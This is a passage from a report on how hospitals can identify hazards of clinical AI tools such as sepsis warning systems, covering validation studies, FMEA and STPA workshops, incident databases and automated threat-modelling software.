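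*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes the development of Sepsis Watch, a warning system at Duke University's hospital. Sepsis has no single correct definition. Different definitions identify different patients, and experts who review the same cases often disagree, so the developers had to specify a "ground truth" themselves.

Without seeing the model, clinicians in a workshop can test the definition of sepsis that the manufacturer used to label the training data. They could apply it to 20 patients whom the ward treated for sepsis last year. If it leaves out four of them, the group can ask what those four have in common, since the model may have learned to give similar patients low scores.

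### A new hospital and a score that changes its meaning

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a sepsis model. According to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, the company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an external evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The evaluation, published by University of Michigan researchers in 2021, also found that at the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis.

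Workshop participants could have suggested that the model might do worse at another hospital. They could have asked how Epic had defined sepsis, which hospitals had supplied the data, and whether anyone outside the company had checked the results. But they could not have arrived at the figure of 0.63 through discussion, because that required running the model on local records. A useful workshop would have ended with a decision to run this test before any nurse received an alert.

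Local testing also has to cover the threshold. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) studied a model that finds hip fractures on X-rays. They trained it on 45,786 images from a hospital in Adelaide. On 400 other images from the same hospital, its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. They then tested it on 81 images from Stanford University's hospital in California.

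| | AUC | Fractures found | Images without a fracture correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, threshold 0.62 | 0.994 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Stanford, threshold 0.62 | 0.980 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Stanford, threshold 0.0001 | 0.980 | 97.4% | 87.8% |

The model still ranked the Stanford patients well, but it scored fractures much lower than in Adelaide, so it missed a quarter of them at the original threshold. The exact figure is uncertain because the Stanford sample contained only 40 fractures, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the drop large enough to make the system unusable there without a new threshold.

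The researchers knew of no earlier report of this behaviour in medical AI, so participants in a workshop held before the study could hardly have predicted it. Participants can now ask for the test. A hospital that adopts the sepsis tool should check how many septic patients score above 70 on its own wards, even if the AUC matches the manufacturer's.

The meaning of a score can also change over time. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites research on four clinical AI systems in use, where calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk) deteriorated earlier and more consistently than ranking. A hospital that monitors only the AUC, which measures ranking, could miss this. *State of the AI* describes a programme that set up a monitoring plan, including a hazard analysis, for each radiology algorithm. Data from use then help show whether the estimated likelihoods were realistic and whether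 the controls work. The programme dates from 2019, but its monitoring began in earnest only in spring 2024.

### Invented diagnoses

A language model produces text that is likely to follow its input, so it can write fluent statements with no basis in a patient's notes. In July 2025, Fortune reported that a London patient had received an invitation to diabetic eye screening although he didn't have diabetes. An AI-generated summary in his medical record had falsely recorded diabetes and suspected heart disease, and included a made-up hospital address. An NHS representative attributed the incident to human error. A member of staff had noticed the mistakes but saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

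The tool wrote records and did not advise on treatment, but doctors base their decisions on such records. A workshop could not have predicted that the tool would wrongly record diabetes for this particular patient. But once told that language models invent details, the clinicians could have listed the inventions most likely to cause harm, such as a false allergy or a wrong dose. They would also have been well placed to ask what happens after a reviewer corrects a summary, which is where the practice's safeguard failed.

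Measuring how often summaries contain fabrications requires a test in which clinicians check each statement against the original documents. They should also look for omissions, which are harder to notice because the summary still reads well. The test needs repeating when the supplier changes the underlying model, since the new version may produce different fabrications.

### When alerts change the next training set

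Developers often retrain a model on newer data. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a spiral, because data collected while one model is in use can help train the next. Retraining the sepsis tool this way could make the next version worse.

Suppose 100 patients are developing sepsis. The tool flags 80 of them, and early antibiotics prevent 40 of those from meeting the definition of sepsis. The records then contain 60 cases of sepsis and 40 apparent false alarms, though all 100 patients had similar early signs. A model trained on these records would underestimate the risk to such patients. As in the asthma problem, treatment hid the danger, but here the tool itself prompted the treatment.

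Clinicians can predict this problem because they know what they do after an alert. Only the developers can say whether the training data record the alerts and treatments, and how the data label patients who recovered early. Before retraining, the developers could ask clinicians to review a sample of the 40 apparent false alarms. The review would not settle every case, because nobody can be certain which patients would have become septic without antibiotics.

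### Looking through the model's mistakes

Liu and colleagues propose an audit that joins FMEA to tests of the model. They adapted it from a general framework for auditing AI, and either developers or hospital staff can carry it out. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping:** The auditors define what the system is for, what effect it should have, and which outcomes would be unacceptable.
2. **Mapping:** They use FMEA to list ways in which the model and the clinical work around it could fail, then rank them.
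3. **Collecting evidence:** They gather earlier test results, a description of the training data, and suitable cases for testing.
4. **Testing:** They examine the model's errors, measure its performance in subgroups, and change its inputs to see whether they can mislead it.
5. **Reflection:** They decide whether to modify the system, restrict it, continue with more oversight, or withdraw it.

The second stage of the audit is the closest to a workshop. Liu and colleagues value FMEA for starting a critical discussion but don't expect it to anticipate every risk. They consider the testing stage the most important part of the audit, apart from acting on the audit's results.

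Auditors don't necessarily need the model's code or training data. A model's errors on its training data often have little to do with its errors in use, so Liu and colleagues treat access to the full training set as a low priority. They would rather have a document that describes the people in that set, and a way to submit new cases and see the results. A hospital could ask the sepsis tool's manufacturer for both before the first workshop.

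The hip-fracture study used this audit and offers unusually direct evidence on what an expert can foresee. Before the tests, a radiologist defined subtypes of fracture by location and appearance. The team measured the model's performance on these subtypes, and on men, women and four age groups, and found nothing obviously wrong. A radiologist then reviewed all the errors and noticed that several involved abnormal bones, such as those affected by Paget's disease, which can deform them. The team searched the 400 images again and found six with abnormal bones or joints. The model's error rate was 50% on these six, compared with 2.5% overall.

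Six cases are too few to establish the error rate, and Liu and colleagues recommend confirming such findings in a larger sample. Radiologists know Paget's disease well, so a gap in medical knowledge doesn't explain why the subgroup was missing from the original list. The list described kinds of fracture, but the errors involved another feature of the bone. A mixed group might have thought of it, but the study didn't convene one, so it can't show whether a workshop would have done better than one radiologist.

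The review also showed that the model had missed a badly displaced fracture that a human would find easy to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that the broken pieces may have formed a curve like the one in an intact hip, but they caution that one error is weak evidence. Clinicians in a workshop would be unlikely to predict this mistake, because they would naturally look for failures among the difficult cases.

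A hospital could bring the model's mistakes to the workshop. For a sepsis tool, the data scientist could run it on last year's records and print the details of 30 sepsis patients it missed. A nurse might notice that many came from the same ward, or that staff had written "seems confused" in notes the tool doesn't read. The group should also see some patients the tool flagged correctly, so that participants don't mistake a feature common to both sets of patients for a cause of error.

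### Diagrams that start before the ward

Most diagrams in earlier studies begin when a model is already in use. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers on STPA and learning systems, most of them about vehicles, ships or robots. Of these papers, 29 modelled only operation, and the other two also covered development. An analysis that covers only operation can miss failures caused by how people collected the data or trained the model. The Fraunhofer study of skin-image diagnosis excluded algorithmic failures entirely.

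Qi and colleagues therefore extended STPA to cover data preparation, training and evaluation. Their version, DeepSTPA, also divides the model into its internal layers. They demonstrated it on a car's emergency brakes. The layers would probably mean little to a nurse, but the development stages are easy to add to a workshop diagram. For the sepsis tool, the group could add a box for the person who decides which patients' records go into the training set, and an arrow to it from the ward for reports of missed cases. If the ward has no way to report missed cases to that person, the group has identified a problem to fix.

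Guide words can prompt similar questions. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP for an underwater vehicle that uses a learned model to find its dock. It adds five guide words for machine learning and gives some older ones, such as "less", new meanings. The last column applies them to the sepsis tool.

| Guide word | Meaning | Possible problem in the sepsis data |
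|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A value or setting is wrong | Staff recorded diagnoses hours late |
| Invalid | A value or data flow may conflict with other parts | Two laboratories reported lactate in different units |
| Incomplete | Part of a value is missing | One hospital's records lack readings taken at night |
| Perturbed | An outside attacker altered the data | An intruder changed patients' outcomes |
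| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data | Experts disagree on whether a patient had sepsis |
| Less | There is too little data | Only 30 patients were on dialysis |

A nurse could suggest the late diagnoses, but the group would need somebody from the manufacturer to answer most of the others. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of guide word is also fairly subjective. A clinical group needn't worry about whether different units are "wrong" or "invalid" as long as somebody mentions them.

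### PHASE and its three case studies

PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) is the adaptation of STPA most relevant to clinical work. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) developed this guideline in *From Silos to Systems* by applying STPA to three systems.

| System | Type of model | Main sources of information |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warnings for premature babies in the Netherlands | Linear regression | A meeting with the developer and a data scientist, and a published paper |
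| Insulin dosing by an artificial pancreas in Canada | Reinforcement learning | Monthly meetings with two researchers |
| Pictures for planning videos | Text-to-image models | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

Only the first of the three systems is a decision-support system in which a clinician makes the final decision. The lead author held one preliminary meeting with the people building it, but held monthly meetings for eight months on the insulin system. The lead author carried out all three analyses, then checked the results with experts and against published research.

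The researchers drew three control diagrams for each system instead of one. Those for the sepsis warnings cover data collection, model development and clinical use. In the data collection diagram, they identified a danger that a diagram of the ward would probably omit. The people preparing the data might choose input variables that reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis, although the system is supposed to give warning before anyone suspects it. With such variables, the system could perform well in tests on old records but give no useful warning about a baby whom no doctor was worried about yet.

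An analyst described this shortcut without running the model, by asking how each decision about the data could be unsafe, which supports the case for foresight. However, Rismani and colleagues do not report that the Dutch developers had made this mistake, or test whether PHASE predicts errors that later occur. Four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline.

PHASE also has a limit that its makers acknowledge. Developers control the data and the model's design, but they do not control what the model learns and sometimes do not understand it. An analyst can ask whether someone chose an unsafe variable, but if every choice was reasonable and the model still learned to rely on the wrong pattern, there may be no unsafe decision to find.

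### A box marked "wrong output"

A group could deal with this uncertainty by drawing a box marked "wrong output" between the patient's readings and the nurse. The diagram would then cover every learned failure, since whatever goes wrong inside the model will come out as a wrong score, but the same box would do this for any other model.

Published analyses include entries for wrong outputs and poor model performance. The underwater-vehicle study lists "wrong outputs" as a danger inside the model, with causes such as unsuitable settings. PHASE lists as a hazard a model that "does not meet performance requirements". An FMEA in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* includes "faulty model prediction" and gives three causes: hardware failure, improper input and a non-robust model.

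FMEA commonly multiplies ratings for how often a failure occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. The non-robust model scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, compared with 5 for hardware failure and 30 for improper input. This high score gives a hospital a reason to investigate, but the entry doesn't identify which patients are at risk, so nobody could use it to choose test cases.

A facilitator can check an entry by imagining that the hospital replaces the model with a competitor's. If the entry would still apply unchanged, the group hasn't yet described a failure specific to this model. For example, "The tool gives a wrong score" could apply to either model. The group could instead write "The tool scores dialysis patients too low because the training data contained only 30 of them", which is specific to this model and suggests a test on past dialysis patients.

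The specific entry has the advantage that a test could show it to be false. If the tool detects sepsis as reliably in dialysis patients as in other patients, the group can record the result and move on. No test could rule out an entry as general as "wrong output".

The generic box is still useful if the group labels it so that readers know the work is unfinished. The label could read "learned failures not yet investigated" and include a date and the name of the person who will examine the model's errors.

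### Barriers that work whatever the cause

The best defence of a generic "model error" box in a threat model is that a hospital can protect patients from an error without knowing its cause. An infusion pump that refuses sudden changes in dose would stop a dangerous change whether it came from a typing mistake or a pattern learned from training data. A nurse who examines every patient at fixed times, before looking at the model's score, could catch septic patients the model misses, even if nobody knows why it misses them. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, accept that machine-learning components are complex and uncertain, but still argue for hazard analysis when developing any product that contains them.

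This defence is sound when an error produces something that a person or machine can recognise, such as a dose ten times the usual amount, which looks wrong whatever caused it. But a sepsis score of 31 looks the same whether the patient is well or the model has missed something.

The quality-management FMEA gives the non-robust model a detection rating of 10, meaning the failure is very hard to notice. For the next step, where a clinician interprets the result, it rates "faulty AI output" at only 2. The low rating therefore depends on clinicians recognising errors that are very hard to detect in the model itself. By contrast, the hip-fracture auditors left detection out of their scores because most of the risks they had listed would be hard to detect in the existing clinical workflow.

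An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) suggests that caution about relying on clinicians to catch a model's errors is justified. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Compared with that baseline, it rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased one. The experiment did not test clinicians treating real patients.

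Some errors never reach a barrier such as staff review. The cost-based algorithm selected patients for extra help, and staff could review the people on its list but had no particular reason to think about anyone who wasn't on it. A second opinion on every selected patient would not have helped the patients left off the list.

A barrier designed without regard to the cause also has to cover every patient. For the five-minute bedside check, that takes an hour and forty minutes of the night nurse's time. If the hospital knows that the tool fails mainly for dialysis patients and two are on the ward, the extra checks take ten minutes. On a busy night, staff are much more likely to complete the shorter round.

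A hospital that knows the cause of a failure can also consider other remedies. Liu and colleagues suggest that if further monitoring confirmed the model's problem with deformed hips, the hospital could stop using it for those patients. Staff would then have to identify them before the model analyses their X-rays. Excluding these patients could also create a two-tier service in which they receive worse care, so the hospital would have to arrange a good alternative.

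## How complete and repeatable are the results?

Two competent teams can analyse the same process and identify mostly different hazards and set different priorities. In one test, two hospital teams used FMEA tables to analyse a drug process. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with a threat diagram or a clinical AI system. It is reasonable to infer that the result applies to those too, since the hazards still come from what a few participants know and remember.

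### Two teams and one process

For *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) recruited two teams from two hospitals in the same NHS trust. The teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is too high. Each team had at least one senior doctor, one senior nurse and one senior pharmacist. The same leader and facilitator ran both sets of meetings but stayed out of the discussion, and each team settled every step by consensus.

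The teams scored each failure by multiplying ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main steps in the process | 8 | 10 | Same basic steps |
| Failures | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Range of risk scores | 12–168 | 32–576 | – |
| Failures scoring 168 or more | 3 | 34 | – |

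Shebl reports a 17% overlap between the failures the two teams listed, but this counts the shared failures twice in the total. The teams listed 83 different failures between them, so the overlap was 20%. Each team found only about a third of the failures the other found.

The rankings differed even more, with no failure appearing in both teams' top five. Team 1 gave its highest scores to problems such as unclear changes on the drug chart, and team 2 to problems such as giving the drug at the wrong time. If the trust had decided to act on every failure that scored 168 or more, it would have had either 3 or 34 to address, depending on which team's scores it used. With a cutoff of 200, it would have acted on none of the failures team 1 scored.

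Much of the gap between the two teams' scores came from their detection ratings. Team 2's total score was 3.2 times team 1's, but only 1.7 times when Shebl left detection out.

The mix of people on each team probably explains some of the differences. Team 1 included a laboratory manager and drew laboratory analysis as a separate step. Team 2 had four pharmacists and drew two separate pharmacy reviews. Some differences may also reflect real differences between the teams' hospitals. For example, team 2 blamed slow test results on an off-site laboratory.

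Low overlap is less of a problem for a list of hazards than for a ranking. A hospital with both lists can merge them and consider 83 failures instead of 50. It can't merge two rankings that disagree about what matters most, and it would normally have only one team's ranking, so it wouldn't know that another team would have chosen differently.

The teams did agree on how the work is done. Shebl later checked their process maps by shadowing pharmacists on the wards for two weeks and visiting the laboratories, and found the same main steps. For the sepsis tool, two groups would probably draw similar diagrams of how a blood result reaches the nurse, but could still disagree about which part of that route is most dangerous.

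### What goes wrong when a group multiplies ratings

Like the ratings in the attack-tree study, FMEA ratings are ordinal, so they show order but not distance. Multiplying them treats them as measured quantities, so the ranking can depend on the arbitrary choice of numbers for the scale.

Suppose a group rates two hazards of the sepsis tool from 1 to 5. It then changes the severity score for death from 5 to 10, because it feels that death should be further from the other levels.

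| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Product after renumbering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses a septic patient on dialysis | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| A false alert leads to needless antibiotics | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

On the new scale, the missed patient ranks first instead of the needless antibiotics, even though the severity levels are in the same order and nobody has changed their mind about either hazard.

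Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe further problems with multiplying three ratings from 1 to 10. If two failures both have a detection rating of 8, one with a severity of 3 and a probability of 8 scores 192, and so does one with a severity of 8 and a probability of 3, although the first is a frequent nuisance and the second a rare but serious injury. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first score but only 24 to the second.

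The scale also has large gaps, because the products can take only 120 different values between 1 and 1,000. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900, so a small change of opinion near the top looks like a big change in risk.

A group still has to decide what to fix first, and Shebl and colleagues accept that scores might help guide the discussion. They worry, however, that groups will aim to lower the scores instead of protecting patients. A group could instead estimate frequencies, as in the CORAS calculation for the sepsis tool, because two missed alerts a month really are twice as many as one. Severity is harder to put on such a scale, so the group could describe it in words and compare likelihoods only among hazards with similar consequences. It would then have to argue openly about whether one death outweighs a dozen courses of needless antibiotics, a judgement that multiplying the scores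 would have hidden.

### Estimating how many hazards nobody found

Potts and colleagues' estimate for the London warfarin clinic used a method called capture–recapture, which works out how much two teams both missed from the overlap between their lists. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards, so its 30 are probably about half of the total:

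estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain.

For the antibiotic teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147 failures, of which they had found 83, or 56%. Even if the teams worked independently and every failure was equally easy to find, this estimate would be imprecise, with a standard margin of error running from about 100 to 185 failures.

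The estimate can be far too low if both teams miss the same kinds of hazard. Suppose the sepsis tool has 100 hazards, 40 of which arise only at night, and nobody on either team has worked nights. The teams would still find 40 and 30 hazards, with the same overlap, and the estimate would still be 60. They would believe they had found 83% of the hazards when they had found 50%.

The estimate can be too low even if no hazard is completely out of reach. Suppose that 40 of the 100 hazards are obvious, so each team has an 80% chance of finding any one of them, and the other 60 are obscure, with a 10% chance each. On average:

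- each team finds 32 obvious hazards and 6 obscure ones, 38 in all
- about 26 hazards are on both lists, nearly all of them obvious
- the estimated total is 38 × 38 / 26 ≈ 55, and the teams have found 50

The analysis now looks about 90% complete, but half of the hazards are missing. Nearly all the missing hazards are obscure, and they probably include failures caused by training data.

Neither antibiotic team listed omitted doses, so no calculation based on their two lists could have revealed that this problem was missing. Shebl and colleagues found that omitted doses were the most commonly reported problem with the two drugs in the trust's own incident database.

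The estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of nurses and the other of developers, their lists may have only 5 hazards in common, and the formula gives 40 × 30 / 5 = 240.

A hospital can get some idea of how complete its threat analysis is by splitting the workshop into two groups for the first hour and comparing the threats they list. If the lists barely overlap, the analysis is probably far from complete, and another session with different people is worthwhile. A large overlap is much weaker evidence of completeness, because the groups may just think alike.

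### Comparing predictions with incident reports

Shebl and colleagues also compared the antibiotic analyses with incidents that staff had reported from January 2006 to January 2009. They excluded incidents outside the scope of the analyses, such as those involving children or dialysis patients, which left 22. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of these. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

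The researchers also tried to show the finished analyses to 56 health professionals who had been invited to take part but had not. Only three replied, all consultants. One pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

The teams' ratings did not match the incident reports. The teams expected most of the failures at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams usually rated severity between 5 and 7 out of 10, but every reported incident had caused minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams imagined the worst result, whereas the people filing reports had seen what happened.

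The paper reports no significant correlation between the two sets of ratings. It gives the correlation coefficients as 0.42 and 0.77, but 0.77 would be a strong correlation, so these figures may be mislabelled p-values.

This comparison does not show that the teams' likelihoods were wrong, because hospital staff report only a small share of incidents. In one study that Shebl and colleagues cite, a reporting system caught only about 6% of the adverse events found by a review of patients' records. At that rate, a failure that happens every month would produce about 0.7 reports a year (12 × 0.06), so it would look like a yearly failure. In another study, spontaneous reports caught 1% of prescribing errors, and at that rate a monthly failure would produce one report about every eight years.

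Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams use incident reports and audits to help find failures. These sources would probably have revealed the omitted doses. But a team that has read the reports can't use the same ones to test how well it predicts failures. A hospital that wants to use reports for both purposes could give the team older ones and keep the latest year's for the test.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

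The largest public source on failures of medical AI is MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of reported problems with medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Clinicians and patients may also report problems.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Of these reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths. Nothing in the text of either death report indicates that the device was to blame.

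Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. One identifies microbes grown from patients' samples, and the other is a home blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four largest product groups account for only 82%. On either figure, the database contains very few reports on most AI devices. Babic and colleagues warn that a high number of reports may simply mean that a manufacturer is careful about reporting.

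They also cite an earlier analysis of reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that problems with how people used the devices were especially likely to cause harm. Those reports covered 266 events:

| Source of the problem | Events | Events in which a patient came to harm |
|---|---|---|
| The device, including the data it captured | 248 | 33 (13%) |
| How people used it | 18 | 10 (56%) |

One model of mammography machine produced 184 of the 266 events, many of them mechanical faults such as parts that moved unexpectedly. Algorithm errors were the main cause of only 25 events. In some of the problems with use, people were having a heart attack while their home heart monitor displayed "normal sinus rhythm". The monitor can detect some irregular heartbeats but not heart attacks, so it was working as designed. At least one person delayed getting help because of the result.

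These reports support the attention workshops give to data feeds and to the person reading the output. They are a poor guide to how often learned models fail, because a mammography arm that moves by itself is much easier to notice than a wrong score.

Recalls give a slightly different picture. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for problems with each device. Among the 43 devices with a recall, the problems that came up most often were:

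- use of the device in a way the manufacturer did not expect (12 devices)
- the software (11 devices)
- wrong or unexpected output (10 devices)

One device could have several of these problems. The researchers found no report or notice for 826 of the 903 devices, yet 22 of these had a recall. Those 22 were about half of all the recalled devices. Some may have had reports that the search missed, since it relied on matching the names of manufacturers and devices. But a hospital that finds no reports about its sepsis tool can't conclude that the tool is safe.

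AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises another study, which counted 182 recall events for 60 of 950 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Because so many problems appear in the first year, a workshop held before launch needs to be followed by at least one more afterwards.

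The relevant reports are hard to find. According to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, the standard names for medical devices include no codes for AI, so the researchers had to screen reports partly by hand. The text-analysis software they tried was not accurate enough.

### Errors that leave no report

Some of a model's errors are hard to notice. For example, a score of 31 for a septic patient looks like any other low score. If the patient becomes very ill the next morning, staff may record late recognition of sepsis without mentioning the tool.

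This distorts a count. Suppose that flat handsets and low scores each delay treatment 100 times, and that staff report 30% of the problems they connect with the tool.

| | Flat handset | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed treatments | 100 | 100 |
| Somebody notices that something went wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Somebody connects it with the tool | 90 | 10 |
| Somebody files a report | 27 | 3 |

Judging by the reports, handsets would seem nine times as much of a problem as the model, although both caused the same number of delays. A hospital that set its priorities by these reports would buy new handset batteries and make no changes to the model.

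Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, give several reasons why people may fail to link harm to an AI tool. Patients and relatives often notice harm early, but they usually can't see that AI played a part. Clinicians may not know which of their software uses AI, and an update can change the risks without their noticing. The paper draws on an expert workshop and interviews, so it explains how such harm could be undercounted but does not measure the undercount.

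The reporting form adds to the problem. Babic and colleagues point out that "malfunction" is a poor description of a model that is used on patients unlike those in its training data, or that works well overall but badly for one ethnic group. Nothing has broken, and the pattern would show up only if somebody compared many cases. But all 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a tool fails at one hospital in particular or has become worse since last year.

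Joyce and colleagues describe an AI flag that Duke University's health system has added to its ordinary incident form. When a report is flagged, a clinician and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual review. This should help with reports that would otherwise have blamed only the staff, but it can't capture the 50 delays in the example that nobody noticed.

### Which estimates to replace with data

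Participants' likelihood estimates are most believable for events they see often and recognise when they happen. A nurse can probably say whether handsets go flat every week or every year, but she can't say how often the tool gives a septic patient a low score, because she finds out about only some of those patients. The antibiotic teams' ratings differed less clearly for probability than for severity and detection, and the difference in probability ratings was not statistically significant. With only 17 shared failures, this is weak evidence that the teams agreed on probability.

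A hospital already holds data that could replace many of the guesses about the sepsis tool:

| What the group has to estimate | Local data |
|---|---|
| How often lactate results are late | Times recorded by the laboratory system |
| How often the tool misses a septic patient | A trial run on last year's records, with misses counted separately for groups such as dialysis patients |
| How quickly nurses respond to an alert | The alert log and the time of the next bedside reading |
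| How often nurses catch a patient whom the tool missed | Records of septic patients who had no alert |
| How often somebody corrects an error before it causes harm | Near misses in incident reports with an AI flag |

Collecting data on every possible failure would be impractical and expensive, as Shebl and colleagues acknowledge. The group can collect data for only the few estimates that would change its decision. For example, if it would add a missing-data warning whether 2% or 10% of lactate results were late, it doesn't need the exact figure.

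Local data also have limits, especially for small groups of patients. In the earlier invented example, a year's records would contain 48 dialysis patients with sepsis. If the tool missed 24 of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. These patients would be better off without the tool if the rate were above 60%, so one hospital's records would not quite be enough to decide whether to use it for them. Pooling records from four similar hospitals would narrow the range to between 43% and 57%, which would be enough.

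## Can software or a language model draw the threat model instead?

Some software produces a threat model by matching a drawing of the system against a library of stored threats, while other software uses a language model to write the threats from a written description. In one radiotherapy study, language models suggested 79 failures that earlier expert analyses had not listed. Nobody seems to have tested whether a hospital with such software could do without the workshop.

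### Matching a drawing against stored threats

Spyderisk, from the University of Southampton, uses a library of stored patterns. The user draws the system as a set of assets, such as data, programs and people, and labels the relations between them. The software then searches the drawing for those patterns. In *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*, Senior and Taylor add machine-learning patterns to the library, which had mainly covered cybersecurity.

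One pattern consists of training data and the algorithm that uses them. If the data lose their integrity, meaning that an accident or an attacker has made them incorrect, the algorithm becomes unreliable. This consequence is also the cause in another pattern, so the software can build a chain:

1. Incorrect training data make the training algorithm unreliable.
2. The algorithm produces incorrect model parameters, the numbers that a model learns.
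3. The incorrect parameters make the model unreliable.
4. The model makes inaccurate predictions.

The chain breaks if somebody validates the model and detects the incorrect parameters.

The software estimates likelihoods by starting from values for how far each component can be trusted and passing them along the chains. It raises a threat's likelihood only when it finds a more likely cause than the current one. As in the attack-tree study, several moderately likely causes together therefore give a threat no higher likelihood than the most likely of them would alone.

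The sepsis tool would match this pattern, but so would any other trained model, which makes the entry as general as a box marked "wrong output". Spyderisk also covers unfair training data, but a user has no reason to rate the data as unfair without knowing that it included only 30 dialysis patients. Senior and Taylor describe this as initial work and report no trial in a hospital.

Another Southampton project extends the chains to patients. Senior, Carmichael and colleagues, in *Knowledge Modelling for Automated Risk Assessment of Cybersecurity and Indirect Patient Harms*, use European guidance on "indirect" harm, which results from a decision that somebody makes, or fails to make, using a device's information. Their treatment patterns work as follows:

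| Problem with the information | Consequence for the patient |
|---|---|
| It is incorrect | Inappropriate treatment |
| It is unavailable | No treatment |
| It is out of date | Inappropriate treatment, or delayed treatment if the person waits for new data |

The example is an app that recommends insulin doses from a glucose sensor and photographs of meals. Spyderisk rated the risk of inappropriate treatment as high and traced it to a false sensor that could pair with the patient's phone in a public place. Secure pairing reduced the risk to medium. Telling the patient to wait for up-to-date instructions removed another route to a wrong dose but created a risk of delay. The sepsis tool presents the same choice, because waiting for the lactate result avoids an incomplete score but delays the alert. Spyderisk displays both risks and leaves the decision to the user.

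The patterns assume the worst case, in which incorrect information always leads to an incorrect decision. They don't account for a nurse who ignores a low score because the patient looks grey, so they couldn't show what happens when the share of wrong scores she catches falls from 70% to 50%. They also cover only non-emergency care, so sepsis would need its own patterns.

### Seven people and a library of 96 threats

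*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people without security training could use a similar tool, ThreatFinderAI. Users draw a system with 72 special symbols, and the tool looks up related threats in published catalogues. These are security threats, such as an attacker corrupting the training data.

Four experts, two in cybersecurity, one in AI security and one in data science, first analysed a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on them, and found 44 threats without using ThreatFinderAI. Seven other people then watched a video tutorial and analysed the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats: two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI.

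Participants also rated the tool's ease of use. Scores ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100 and averaged 62, which the researchers call acceptable.

With only seven participants, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. The researchers take the result as a sign that knowledge of AI helps, but the pharmacist succeeded too, and seven people are too few to establish much about that.

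The study's design also made success easier. The tool's library contained 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list, so participants had to recognise threats rather than think of them. Someone who drew the platform correctly and accepted every suggestion could have found all 44, along with many irrelevant ones. The researchers say that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but don't report how many each participant kept. Nobody did the task with a printed list of the threats, so the study can't show whether the software helped more than its library alone would have.

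### Writing the model from a description

*From Manual to Automated Cyber Risk Assessment* (Erdogan, Gillette and colleagues, 2026) presents the CORAS Threat Modeler, an open-source tool. The user describes a system in ordinary language. Several language-model agents then retrieve material from CAPEC and CWE, public catalogues of attack patterns and software weaknesses, and draw a threat model in the CORAS diagram language.

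The researchers evaluated the tool in three case studies, at one hospital and two medical device manufacturers. It produced readable models with correct notation and relevant risks, and made starting easier for non-experts. The researchers acknowledge that it needs to cover a broader range of risks, offer more flexible risk treatments and become easier to use.

The gap in risk coverage is the most serious of these, because readers may not notice a missing arrow. The two catalogues would help with an intruder who alters blood results, but are much less likely to help with a night nurse who writes readings on paper. To include the nurse, the tool would depend on the user's description or the language model's general knowledge.

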